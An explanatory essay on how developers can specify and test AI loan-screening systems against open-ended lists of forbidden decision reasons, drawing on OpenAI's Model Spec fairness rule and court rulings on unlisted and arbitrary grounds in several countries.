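# Specifying and testing AI behaviour against open-ended lists of impermissible reasons

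## What it means to forbid reasons that nobody has listed

Many rules about how people are treated forbid certain reasons for a decision rather than certain outcomes. A bank may refuse someone a loan, for example, but not because of their race, sex or religion. Rule-writers cannot foresee every bad reason, so they often list a few and add a catch-all phrase such as "or any other irrelevant ground". Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write open-ended rules like these for systems that help make decisions about people. They then have to get the system to avoid bad reasons that the rule doesn't list, and test whether it does.

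### A loan rule and three ways to break it

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives, one small piece at a time. Suppose a bank uses one to screen loan applications. Each file contains the applicant's income, debts, repayment history and address, and a paragraph by the applicant explaining what the money is for. The bank instructs the model to "decide on ability to repay, never on race, sex, religion or any other irrelevant ground".

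To check the model, the bank takes a few thousand files, changes the stated race, sex or religion in each, and runs both versions through it. On average, the model approves both versions equally often, but it may still be breaking the rule.

The model may favour formal writing. Two applicants might have the same income and debts, but one writes "I wish to consolidate two existing loans" and the other writes "need to sort my cards out". If the model approves the formal writer more often, writing style is a *decision criterion*, which is any feature of a case that changes the decision, whether or not the decider mentions it. Race, sex and religion are *listed grounds*, criteria that the rule forbids by name. Writing style is an *unlisted criterion*, which the rule does not name but may still forbid. The bank's check missed it because nobody rewrote the paragraphs in a different style.

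The bank's model may use the applicant's postcode. In a city where most people of one religion live in a few districts, an address reveals much about the applicant's religion. If the model gives applicants from those districts lower scores because of what the address reveals about religion, the postcode is a *proxy*, a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden criterion and affects the decision through that information. Changing the stated religion would not expose the proxy, because the address still provides the same information. The bank could instead compare approval rates between religious groups. It would find a gap, but the gap alone would be weak evidence that the model was using religion, because the districts may also differ in income and debt.

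The model may also have no stable reason for its decision. Suppose the bank submits one file ten times and the model approves it six times. This can happen because the software that runs a language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random. Men and women, or members of different religions, may have the same chance of approval, so a comparison between groups shows no difference, but an applicant whose file is run once and refused has still lost a loan by chance.

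People call all of these decisions arbitrary, and the word has two senses here. A decision may rest on an *irrelevant reason*, meaning one unconnected with its proper purpose, or it may show *inconsistency*, meaning the same case could as easily have gone the other way. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the model approves a given file. A change in *p* when someone changes only an irrelevant detail indicates an irrelevant reason, while a *p* well away from 0 and 1 indicates inconsistency. At *p* = 0.6, two independent runs on the same file disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

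Either fault can occur without the other. A model that refuses every informal writer is consistent, and a model whose decisions vary only for borderline incomes may be using nothing irrelevant. Fixing one fault can also make the other worse. Suppose *p*, the probability of approval, is 0.6 for a file in formal prose and 0.4 for the same file in informal prose. If the bank runs each file many times and takes the majority verdict, its decisions become almost fully consistent. But the formal writer now gets the loan nearly every time and the informal writer almost never does, so the gap between their approval rates grows from 20 percentage points to nearly 100.

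### Cause, correlation and citation

A feature *causes* a decision if changing only that feature in the file would change the decision or its probability. A feature merely *correlates* with the decision if approved and refused applicants differ in it but changing it would have no effect. For example, applications sent on weekday mornings might be approved more often because retired people with no mortgage tend to send them then, but changing the time on the form would not improve anyone's chances.

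A model can also *cite* a feature in its *stated reasoning*, the text in which it explains or works out its decision. It might write that it declined an applicant because their debts were too high for their income. If the bank halves the debts in the file and the model declines again with the same *p*, the cited reason had no effect on that decision. The opposite case matters more for open-ended rules. A feature such as formal writing may change the decision without appearing in the stated reasoning, which makes it an *unstated factor*.

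A bank may not even see all of the reasoning. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that some of its models reason through a problem in a hidden message before they answer. Users and outside developers see at most a summary of that message. OpenAI says it hides the message because the text may contain content that breaks the company's own policies and because competitors could profit from it.

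For the imaginary bank, the features of a file might sort as follows.

| Feature | Does changing it alone change the decision? | Do approved and refused applicants differ in it? | Does the model cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal writing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Years in current job | No | No | Yes |
| Hour of submission | No | Yes | No |
| Stated religion, with postcode as its proxy | No | Yes | No |

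The hour of submission and the stated religion have the same answers in every column, although the first is a harmless coincidence and the second conceals a breach of the rule. To tell them apart, the bank has to look at what the postcode contributes and why.

### Closed lists, open lists and permitted reasons

One basic form of rule is the *closed list*, which forbids only the grounds it names. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, names race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and a few others. Under a closed list, nobody has to ask whether formal writing is a bad reason in itself, because it matters only if it stands in for a named ground.

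An *open list* names some forbidden grounds as examples and also forbids others like them. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights "on any ground such as sex, race, colour, language, religion", lists several more grounds, and ends with "or other status". A phrase like "or other status" is called a *catch-all clause*, and courts have often had to decide how far such clauses reach.

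A *permitted-reasons rule* instead names the criteria that may count and forbids all others. The bank could have written "decide only on income, existing debts and repayment history". This makes a breach much easier to recognise, since anything else that moves the decision counts as one, and nobody needs to argue about whether prose style resembles race. However, whoever drafts the rule has to think of every good reason in advance. An applicant with a signed job offer or a wealthy guarantor may well be able to repay, but the bank's rule would exclude both facts. The rule also doesn't deal with proxies, because a permitted input can carry forbidden information, or with a model that decides inconsistently.

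The bank's actual instruction combines a permitted reason, "ability to repay", which is very general, with an open list of forbidden ones. Its catch-all, "irrelevant ground", also works differently from the European "other status". To apply the European phrase, a reader asks whether a ground is the same sort of thing as the named ones, such as sex or birth. To apply the bank's, a reader asks whether the ground bears on repayment, the purpose of the decision. Formal writing is hardly a status in the ordinary sense, so it might fall outside the European wording and still be covered by the bank's.

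### The fairness rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that little independent guidance exists for writing them. OpenAI trains its models towards the principles in its document, one of which is an unusually open-ended rule about impermissible reasons.

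In the "Uphold fairness" section of the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI instructs the model to be fair by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". When the model helps users make decisions, it should not discriminate or show preference based on "demographic details or protected traits" unless law or context requires it. OpenAI's example of the exception is an age restriction on a service. The model should also apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations".

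The rule names two classes, demographic details and protected traits, without mentioning race or sex, and leaves the model to work out what belongs in them. The instruction to ignore irrelevant details is broader because it covers any detail, whether or not it describes a person. A model that favoured loan files written in formal prose would break this instruction if prose style had nothing to do with repayment. The sentence about applying the same standards in similar situations addresses inconsistency. The rule has no sentence about proxies, so a reader has to infer that preferring some postcodes for what they reveal about religion amounts to preferring by religion.

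OpenAI gives the section its highest level of authority, "root", which neither developers nor users can override. A bank's instruction to prefer one religion would therefore not override it. The exception for what context requires is harder to interpret, because most context comes from those same developers and users. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-ranking messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. If a lender writes that marital status matters for a particular loan, it is unclear whether the model should treat this as context or as an attempt to evade the rule.

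OpenAI illustrates the rule with two requests. A user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike from 1 to 5, and the model gives it a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. Another 5 would comply with the rule, but a 4.5 would violate it because only the student's name has changed. In a *paired test* like this one, a tester shows a system two versions of a case that differ in one detail and compares the decisions.

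The example is a very clear illustration, but a single pair of scores would not show why Maria's was lower. The model may have marked her down for being a woman, or reacted to the national origin that her name suggests. It may also have produced the 4.5 by chance, regardless of the name, and might have given Mike the same score on another run. OpenAI's rule covers all of these cases, but each would need a different fix, and a developer would have to repeat both requests many times to know which fix to try.

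Under the ban, the model may not use these traits as reasons for a decision, but it may discuss them. In the same section, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for average scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, by ethnicity and parental education. The model should look up and report the figures, and refusing counts as a violation.

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. That is also the argument for leaving a list of bad reasons open. The new version groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),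 care includes following relevant social and professional norms. For a loan screener, these would presumably include fair-lending norms.

Neither Newsroom America's summary nor *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the fairness rule among the changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. This suggests that the rule survived in substance. It is weaker evidence that the rule kept its wording or rank, because Mowshowitz also found many passages moved or reworded, and at least one principle, on controlling side effects, demoted from root level to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz also reports that the new text drops the section "Love humanity", which in 2025 contained the related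 instruction to "treat all demographics equally".

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The same objection applies to the Mike and Maria example, since nobody would defend giving a lower mark to an identical proof. The example doesn't help a model decide whether it may consider an applicant's prose style or postcode. A published rule is also poor evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI concedes, as Constantin notes, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and it conceded the same in the 2025 version.

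### What moves the decision, and what may move it

The bank can test whether formal writing raises an applicant's chances by rewriting the paragraphs, running the files again and counting the outcomes. But whether formal writing is an impermissible reason is a judgement, which more runs can't settle.

Suppose the lender replies, correctly, that people who write carefully also repay more reliably. Formal writing is then statistically relevant. But the same defence would not justify a model's use of race, even in a population where race predicted repayment, because the rule forbids race outright. So "irrelevant" in the bank's instruction has to cover some factors that would improve the prediction but that a lender should still not use, and the instruction doesn't specify which. One might ask whether the applicant could have chosen otherwise, or whether the criterion falls hardest on people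 with little schooling or people writing in a second language. Two banks could accept the same measurement, consider these questions and reach opposite verdicts.

This is a reason to keep the two questions apart when reporting a test. Others can check a finding that formal writing raises approvals by eight percentage points, and a lender, a regulator and an applicant can then argue about whether that effect is permissible. Calling the model "biased" already assumes an answer to that question. A tester who measures only the criteria that already look objectionable will also miss most of the ones that nobody thought to list.

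## Court decisions on which unlisted grounds count

Deciding whether a lender's model may favour formal writers takes judgement, and courts have made similar judgements for decades. When a list of forbidden grounds ends with a phrase such as "or other status" and somebody complains about a ground that the list doesn't name, judges have to decide whether the phrase covers it.

Courts usually decide in two stages. They first settle whether the catch-all clause covers the ground. If it does, they hear the government's or the employer's defence of the unequal treatment, and they may accept it. An unlisted ground can therefore count as a ground of discrimination and still be a lawful reason in a particular case.

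### "Other status" in the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention, set out its basic test for "other status" in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v Denmark* (1976). Danish parents objected to compulsory sex education in state schools, arguing that Denmark discriminated by excusing children from religious instruction but not from these lessons. The Court said that Article 14 covers unequal treatment based on a "personal characteristic", meaning something that distinguishes persons or groups from each other. It rejected the parents' complaint because it considered religious instruction different in kind from teaching facts.

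The phrase leaves open how personal the characteristic has to be. The length of a prison sentence is a hard case, since a judge imposes it but the prisoner's conduct leads to it. Mr Clift was serving 18 years in England for crimes that included attempted murder. The Parole Board recommended his early release, and the responsible minister refused. The minister could not have refused if the sentence had been shorter than 15 years or a life sentence. Clift argued that his sentence length was a status.

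The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, rejected the argument in *Clift, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* (2006). The judges reasoned that "other status" could not cover every ground, because there would then be no point in naming any. They looked for a personal characteristic in the sense of the Danish case and found none. Clift then took his case to the European Court in Strasbourg. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to Equality*, the main issue there was whether a status could come from a legal classification or from the complainant's own conduct. The court held in *Clift v The United Kingdom* (2010) that it could. It also found no objective justification for the different release rules, so Clift won.

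The European Court has since read the clause broadly. In *Biao v Denmark (judgment)* (2014) it called the list in Article 14 illustrative and required only an "identifiable characteristic". Residence, immigration status, health and being a remand prisoner have all qualified, according to legalblog.ie's *Other Equality Grounds [ECHR]*. But in an English case about how long an unmarried couple had lived together, the judge warned against defining a status simply by the treatment that the claimant complains of, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Article 14 ECHR*. "Prisoners serving 15 years or more" passes this check, while "prisoners whom the minister may refuse to release" fails because it only restates the complaint.

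For some years, the British and European rulings on sentence length coexisted. Frank Stott was serving an extended sentence, which English judges give to offenders they consider dangerous. He could seek parole only after two-thirds of his custodial term, while other prisoners with fixed sentences could seek it after half. New Law Journal's *Human rights* (2017) reports that the lower court would have found a breach, but held that it had to follow the House of Lords and find no status. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Stott) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2018), most of the judges accepted that the extended sentence gave Stott a status.

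Stott still lost, by three votes to two. The summary *Extended Determinate Sentence created Other Status* records that the two dissenting judges saw no justification for holding him longer than a prisoner with a discretionary life sentence, who was likely to be more dangerous. After rulings like these, claimants can establish a status more easily, and the argument tends to move on to whether the treatment was justified.

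### Analogous grounds in Canada

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids discrimination and, after the words "in particular", names nine grounds, including race, religion, sex and age. Courts can add others, which they call *analogous grounds* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Equality Rights*, 2019). The Supreme Court of Canada accepted the first, non-citizenship, in *Andrews v Law Society of British Columbia* (1989). Mark Andrews, a British subject living permanently in Canada, could not practise law in British Columbia because he was not a citizen. The judges compared non-citizens with the groups the Charter names and stressed that non-citizens lacked political power.

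In *Corbiere v Canada* (1999), the Court turned the comparison into a test. A ground is analogous if it is a personal characteristic that is immutable, or one that a person could change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. Religion is the usual example of the second kind. The claimants belonged to a First Nation but lived off its reserve, and federal law barred them from voting in its elections. The Court accepted "Aboriginality-residence" as a ground, distinguishing a member's decision to live on or off the reserve from an ordinary choice of address, which would presumably not have qualified. In *R v Malmo-Levine* (2003), the Court refused to treat a taste for marijuana as a ground because it was a lifestyle choice.

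Few grounds have passed the test. The Ontario Bar Association's *Intersectionality in Section 15 Discrimination Claims* lists only three besides those from *Andrews* and *Corbiere*: sexual orientation, marital status, and living away from one's own self-governing Indigenous community.

The Supreme Court of Canada had an opportunity to revise the test in March 2026, in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda*. Bijou Kanyinda had entered Quebec with three young children and claimed refugee protection. She had a work permit but needed childcare to work. Quebec subsidised childcare for citizens, permanent residents, foreign students and several other groups, but not for people awaiting a decision on a refugee claim. Among other arguments, she asked the courts to recognise immigration status as a new ground. The trial court declined, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Refugee claimants in Quebec eligible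 for subsidized daycare*.

Chief Justice Wagner accepted refugee claimant status as an analogous ground, although the status is temporary and so fits the immutability test poorly. Campbell (2026), in *A Bright Future for Canadian Equality Law?*, reads the opinion as replacing immutability with a set of factors: human dignity, stereotyping, historical disadvantage, vulnerability, marginalisation, membership of a small and separate minority, and whether legislators and jurists have already recognised the ground. The Chief Justice may not have abandoned immutability entirely, since he reportedly also described the status as immutable. Justice Côté, dissenting, wrote that refugee claimant status "is not and cannot be recognized as a new analogous ground".

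The other seven judges decided the case without settling the question. Schmitz (2026), in *Exclusion of refugee claimants from subsidized childcare*, reports that the six-judge majority expressly left it open. The majority relied on sex, a listed ground, because women do more of the childcare and the exclusion therefore fell harder on them. They found indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. St-Hilaire (2026), in *Supreme Court of Canada Rules that Excluding Refugee Claimants from Subsidized Childcare*, sees this choice as a sign of how flexible the Canadian law on indirect discrimination has become. The remedy covers every refugee claimant with children in Quebec, including fathers, so in practice Kanyinda's side gained as much as it would have from a new ground. But the immutability test remains in place, although one judge offered an alternative.

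### "Any other arbitrary ground" in South Africa

In *Harksen v Lane* (1997), South Africa's Constitutional Court held instead that an unlisted ground counts if it is based on attributes or characteristics with the "potential to impair the fundamental human dignity of persons as human beings", or to affect them in a comparably serious way. Whether the person could change the characteristic may be relevant but is not decisive. A person who relies on an unlisted ground must also prove that the discrimination was unfair, which courts presume when the ground is listed.

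When Jeanette Harksen's husband became insolvent, the insolvency law transferred her property to an official until she could show that it was hers. The majority accepted that treating people differently because of their close relationship with an insolvent spouse could demean them, so the ground counted. But they held that the discrimination was not unfair, because the law protected creditors from couples who hid assets in each other's names.

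The Employment Equity Act, which governs South African workplaces, has a different catch-all clause. Section 6(1) lists 19 grounds, according to the law firm Werksmans, and ends with "or on any other arbitrary ground". Parliament added the word "arbitrary" by amendment, and it could be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, an employer breaks the law by treating workers differently for any irrational and unjustifiable reason. On the narrow reading, the ground has to resemble the listed ones and threaten dignity in the same way.

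According to Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Employment Alert* (2019), South Africa's Parliament created two new kinds of security post, with 66 vacancies in all, and 69 members of its existing protection service then sued over the difference in pay. The employees argued for the broad reading and Parliament for the narrow one. The Labour Court ruled against the employees in *Naidoo and Others v Parliament of the Republic of South Africa* (2018), and the Labour Appeal Court confirmed the narrow reading in 2020.

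That keeps ordinary pay disputes out of discrimination law, but it gives the added word "arbitrary" very little effect. The case note *Discrimination on an 'arbitrary ground' and the right of access to justice* observes that the appeal court rejected the grammatical meaning of "arbitrary ground" and treated the phrase as equivalent to "unlisted ground", which raises the question of what the amendment was for. The bank's phrase "any other irrelevant ground" could lead to the same dispute. A developer may mean "any reason unconnected with repayment", while a careful reader, human or machine, takes it to mean "any reason resembling race, sex or religion".

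### Closed lists in EU law

The European Union's equality directives, which set out what member states must forbid in their own laws, mostly contain closed lists. The employment directive names religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Other directives cover sex and racial or ethnic origin.

A Danish municipality dismissed Karsten Kaltoft, a childminder, after about 15 years, and he claimed that his obesity was the reason. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice refused to extend the employment directive's closed list of grounds to obesity by analogy. That left the question of whether obesity could fall under disability, which is on the list. The court held that obesity could be a disability if it caused a long-term limitation that kept someone from taking part in working life on equal terms with others. The Danish court then had to decide whether Kaltoft's obesity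 had that effect.

A closed list can also push officials into odd classifications. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) gives the example of Dutch blood banks that turned away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. Dutch equality law had no health exception for direct discrimination by sexual orientation. The Equal Treatment Commission wanted to allow the exclusion, so it decided that the blood banks were distinguishing by sexual behaviour. That made the discrimination indirect, so the commission could accept a general justification.

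### Browsers, house numbers and groups without a name

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote their comparison with algorithms in mind. Algorithms can treat people differently based on characteristics that aren't on any list. For example, some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C, presumably because those addresses were associated with more accidents in past data. An online shop might likewise charge users of one web browser more after learning that they pay less attention to price.

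Most unlisted criteria correlate with a listed ground. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a case, which they admit is far-fetched, where the criteria do not. An electricity company identifies a group of people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. Five per cent of them leave the company with an average debt of €1,000, so it demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group. The group has the same mix of ethnicities, ages and sexes as the whole country. Someone in the other 95% may still object to having to pay a large deposit because of their car and birth year, but they would have no discrimination claim under a closed list.

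They compare closed lists with two alternatives. One is a rule with no list, such as Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which "everyone is equal before the law". The other is an open list like the one in Article 14, which they call "semi-closed".

| | Closed list | Open list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone challenge a house-number surcharge directly? | No | Yes, if a court accepts the ground | Yes |
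| Do companies know in advance what the law forbids? | Mostly | Partly, from the named examples | Hardly, until courts build up rulings |
| Who chooses the grounds? | Legislators | Legislators, then courts | Courts |
| Main weakness | Easy to evade with a harmless-looking criterion | Disputes about likeness | Courts may have to hear trivial complaints |

They recommend an open list of grounds together with an open set of justifications. An insurer could defend its house-number surcharge by showing that it was necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to the disadvantage. The named grounds would serve as benchmarks, so the insurer would need weightier reasons the more its criterion resembled them, for example by reflecting a similar prejudice or stereotype.

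This seems a sensible compromise, but it doesn't remove the burden of justification. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius fault a rule without a list partly because companies might have to justify every distinction that an algorithm draws. Yet they also want organisations to be able to show a fair and reasonable justification for all AI-driven differences in treatment. The benchmarks only change how hard those differences are to justify.

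Some evidence suggests that ordinary people extend the list in a similar way. Heidary, van der Rest and Custers (2024), in *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing*, asked 727 Dutch consumers about 25 criteria that a shop might use to set individual prices. Their views broadly matched the law, but they judged pricing by intelligence or physical appearance about as harshly as pricing by the prohibited grounds. A survey cannot show whether people are right to resent a criterion, and attitudes to prices may not carry over to loans.

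Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, doubts that likeness to the listed grounds can protect people from algorithmic sorting. Algorithms may group people as dog owners or video gamers, or by a pattern in their mouse movements or web traffic that no human could describe. Wachter lists four features that have made groups seem worthy of protection: the members did not choose the characteristic, it has no relevance to merit, they have a history of oppression, and society recognises them as a group. Algorithmic groups typically lack most of these features. For example, people who scroll in a certain way have not been oppressed for it.

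Wachter argues that algorithmic groups still deserve protection, because membership works like an immutable characteristic for the people in them. Members can't see that they belong to a group, and it may change without notice, so they can't leave it even if the behaviour that put them there, such as how they scroll, would be easy to change. An applicant whom a lender rejects for unknown patterns in their web traffic can't plan around those patterns, whereas a student who knows that a university selects by grades can work for better ones. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and attributes it to the groups' opacity, vagueness and instability, to the fact that people become members involuntarily and without seeing it happen, and to the lack of any social concept for the groups.

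One objection is that this would make nearly every classification suspect. Hardly anyone knows all the inputs to their credit score, so each input would qualify. Wachter's own standard makes the problem worse, because it says a good criterion should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable, and Wachter writes that AI makes this "effectively impossible" in practice. If so, the theory would rule out income as well as mouse movements as variables in a complex credit model, and a court would again face the House of Lords' worry that the list no longer has any effect.

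Wachter can limit the claim to important goods such as loans, jobs and education, which would exclude film recommendations. But it would still cover almost everything in lending. The argument is stronger as a case for disclosure than as a way of choosing which criteria to forbid.

### Formal writing under each test

None of these laws would directly govern the bank's loan screener, because the Convention and the Charter bind governments and the South African statute covers workplaces. But suppose a court applied each test to a lender that prefers formal prose.

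| Test | What the judge would ask | Does formal writing count as a ground? |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Is it an identifiable characteristic, apart from the treatment itself? | Probably |
| Canada, immutability | Could the applicant change it without an unacceptable cost to identity? | Probably not |
| Canada, the Chief Justice's factors | Does it go with stereotypes, disadvantage and marginalisation? | Perhaps, for some dialects |
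| South Africa, dignity | Could it impair the applicant's dignity? | Perhaps |
| South Africa, broad reading (rejected) | Is it irrational and unjustifiable? | Only if it has no bearing on repayment |
| EU directives | Is it on the list? | No |
| Wachter | Can applicants see it and change it? | Yes, while the lender keeps it secret |

The Canadian immutability test and the European test differ most clearly on writing style. An applicant can have a friend or a chatbot rewrite a paragraph in five minutes, so style is about as changeable as anything in the file, which counts against it under the Canadian test. Changeability need not matter to a European judge, since Clift's prison sentence counted as a status even though it resulted from what he had done. Under the dignity test, much depends on what the model penalises. Marking someone down for writing as people from their community speak comes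 closer to treating them as inferior than marking them down for a missing comma.

Each of the two South African readings can cover a case that the other excludes. The broad reading covers writing style if it has nothing to do with repayment, even when nobody's dignity is at stake. If careful writers do repay more reliably, the lender is probably not liable under the broad reading, but a judge using the dignity test could still count style as a ground and then ask whether its use was unfair.

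The answer also depends on which grounds are listed. Article 14 and the South African statute both list language, which is closely related to prose style. The Canadian list doesn't, so a Canadian claimant would have to argue from ethnic origin or disability, which are less closely related. Whether the bank discloses its criterion matters only under Wachter's theory. If the bank announced that it preferred formal prose, applicants could adapt, and the criterion would lose much of its artificial immutability without becoming any more relevant to repayment.

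### A test of likeness without a fixed procedure

A developer can give a catch-all clause some content by asking, as in these cases, how far a new criterion resembles the listed ones and in what respect. The list must contain enough grounds for that comparison. OpenAI's fairness rule names no particular trait, so a model has to supply its own examples first. A developer could name several grounds and explain why each is included, such as that people cannot change it, that it has long been used as an excuse to exclude them, or that its use demeans them. The Canadian Chief Justice's factors would make a reasonable first draft of these reasons.

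A developer could also copy the courts' two stages. A model that treats every criterion resembling a listed ground as forbidden would have ruled for Stott and Harksen, who both lost. To avoid this, the model would also need to be told what can justify using such a criterion and who has to show that justification.

The cases do not provide a procedure that gives the same answer each time. The House of Lords and the European Court applied the same phrase to the same prisoner and disagreed. In Kanyinda's case the judges had arguments from 26 interveners and wrote 403 paragraphs, and the two who ruled on the new ground reached opposite conclusions. A lawyer for one intervener, the Canadian Constitution Foundation, told Schmitz that the majority's approach relies heavily on how judges characterise disadvantage and so limits predictability. The foundation was not neutral, since it had warned about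 the effect on governments' freedom to design social programmes, but the complaint is fair. A language model that applies a likeness test afresh to each of thousands of loan files could easily treat informal prose as a forbidden ground in one file and a permitted one in the next.

Courts limit this problem through precedent. Once the Supreme Court of Canada recognizes an analogous ground, later judges accept it without repeating the argument. A developer could similarly decide once, with reasons, whether a lender's model may consider prose style, and add the decision to the model's instructions. The catch-all would then apply only to criteria the developer had not yet ruled on, and the model's answers about those could still vary.

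## Court decisions on whether a reason is arbitrary

Under most catch-all clauses, a loan applicant who is treated worse for writing informally has to show that writing style resembles race, religion or another listed ground. Other branches of law let a complainant challenge the reason itself without making that comparison. A judge may ask whether the reason relates to the purpose of the decision, whether similar people got similar treatment, or whether the stated reason was the real one. These rules mostly bind governments and courts, so they would not govern a private bank's loan screener, but each suggests a way to test it.

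### Relevance to the purpose of a power

The best-known English statement on irrelevant reasons comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (decided in 1947 and usually cited as 1948, when it was published). The council let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admit no children under 15, even with an adult, and the cinema's owners sued. Lord Greene explained that a public body with legal discretion must consider whatever the statute requires and disregard anything irrelevant. His example of acting on a bad reason, taken from an earlier case, was dismissing a teacher for having red hair.

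The cinema lost. Children's health was plainly relevant to the licence, and Lord Greene thought this almost settled the case. A court could still intervene if no reasonable authority could have made the decision, but proving that would take "something overwhelming". English judges therefore examined fairly closely what kind of reason a council had used, but hardly reviewed how much weight the council gave it.

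When a statute does not list the relevant factors, judges infer them from its purpose. The leading example is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England had to sell their milk to a national board, which paid them 1.19 pence a gallon more than farmers in the far west. They thought their lower transport costs justified a gap of about 3.5 pence. The other regions, which controlled the board, would have had to pay for the increase. The farmers asked the minister to send their complaint to an investigating committee, but he refused, claiming an "unfettered discretion".

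In one of its letters, the ministry had said that if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect the minister to act on it. Lord Reid said that Parliament had granted the discretion so that it would be used to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", and that avoiding embarrassment would be a bad reason for refusing. He also said that a minister could not escape review by giving no reasons. The minister had to consider the complaint again, although he could still disagree with the committee afterwards if he thought other public interests mattered more.

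Whether a reason is arbitrary depends largely on how broadly a judge reads the purpose. In a 1915 case that Lord Greene discussed, two of three judges struck down a similar limit on children in cinemas because they saw no connection between children's general welfare and the use of a building for showing films. Lord Greene thought this view much too narrow. The bank has the same difficulty, since an applicant's likelihood of buying its insurance is irrelevant if the purpose of screening is to predict repayment, but relevant if the purpose is profitable lending.

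In the United States, federal judges can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The US Supreme Court explained what this means in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). The road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It then learned that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and that owners could easily and permanently detach most of them. The agency scrapped the whole requirement.

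The court named four defects that normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicted the evidence before it.
- Its decision was too implausible to reflect expertise or a mere difference of opinion.

The agency had ignored the obvious option of requiring airbags. In court, the car makers' lawyers gave several reasons against airbags, but the judges refused to consider those reasons because the agency had not given them itself.

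All nine US Supreme Court justices agreed about the airbags, but they split five to four over the detachable belts. The majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since a driver who reattaches an automatic belt stays protected until somebody detaches it. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the minority, found the agency's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. Reviewers who agree on the standard may still disagree about whether a particular explanation meets it.

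Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must decide whether an agency acted within its legal powers before they ask whether it acted arbitrarily. An agency can give excellent reasons for doing something it had no authority to do. The bank should likewise check for listed grounds before it asks which criteria predict repayment.

### One person treated differently

Relevance review starts from a reason, but sometimes a person knows only that others were treated better. Grace Olech and her husband asked their village to connect them to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of their land for access, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. It relented after three months. Olech sued, and she suspected that the demand was revenge for an earlier lawsuit she had won.

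In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a person can bring an equality claim as a "class of one" if officials intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar position, with no rational basis. The Court let Olech's suit against the village proceed without requiring her to belong to any group or prove the village's motive. Justice Breyer agreed with the result but worried that the rule could turn ordinary planning mistakes into constitutional cases. He was reassured because Olech had also alleged ill will.

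The US Supreme Court limited the rule eight years after *Olech*, in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist lost her job at a state laboratory. A jury rejected her claims of discrimination by race, sex and national origin but found that her managers had acted for "arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons". The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims. It reasoned that decisions about staff rest on many subjective judgements that are hard to put into words, whereas Olech's treatment could be measured against a clear standard of 15 feet.

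Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a police officer who tickets one driver on a road where nearly everyone is speeding, with no particular reason for choosing that driver. The driver has no equality claim, but would have one if the officer had chosen by race. In dissent, Justice Stevens pointed out that the state had offered no explanation for dismissing Engquist, and said the majority was using a "meataxe" where a scalpel would do.

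The speeding example resembles a model that approves the same file on six runs out of ten. However, the officer cannot stop every speeder, whereas a bank's model can apply one standard to every file unless the bank has fewer loans to give than qualified applicants. The bank would do better to rely on the other part of the ruling and argue that creditworthiness calls for subjective judgement, although that argument would be awkward for a lender that bought the software to make its decisions more uniform.

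### Manifest arbitrariness in India

Indian judges have gone further and treated arbitrariness as a breach of equality in itself. Under their older test, a law could treat groups differently if an intelligible difference between them was rationally connected to the law's purpose. In *E. P. Royappa v State of Tamil Nadu* (1974), a senior civil servant challenged his transfer to another post. He lost, but Justice Bhagwati wrote that equality is "antithetic to arbitrariness", so an arbitrary act by the state is also an unequal one. On this view, a complainant does not have to show that anyone else was treated better.

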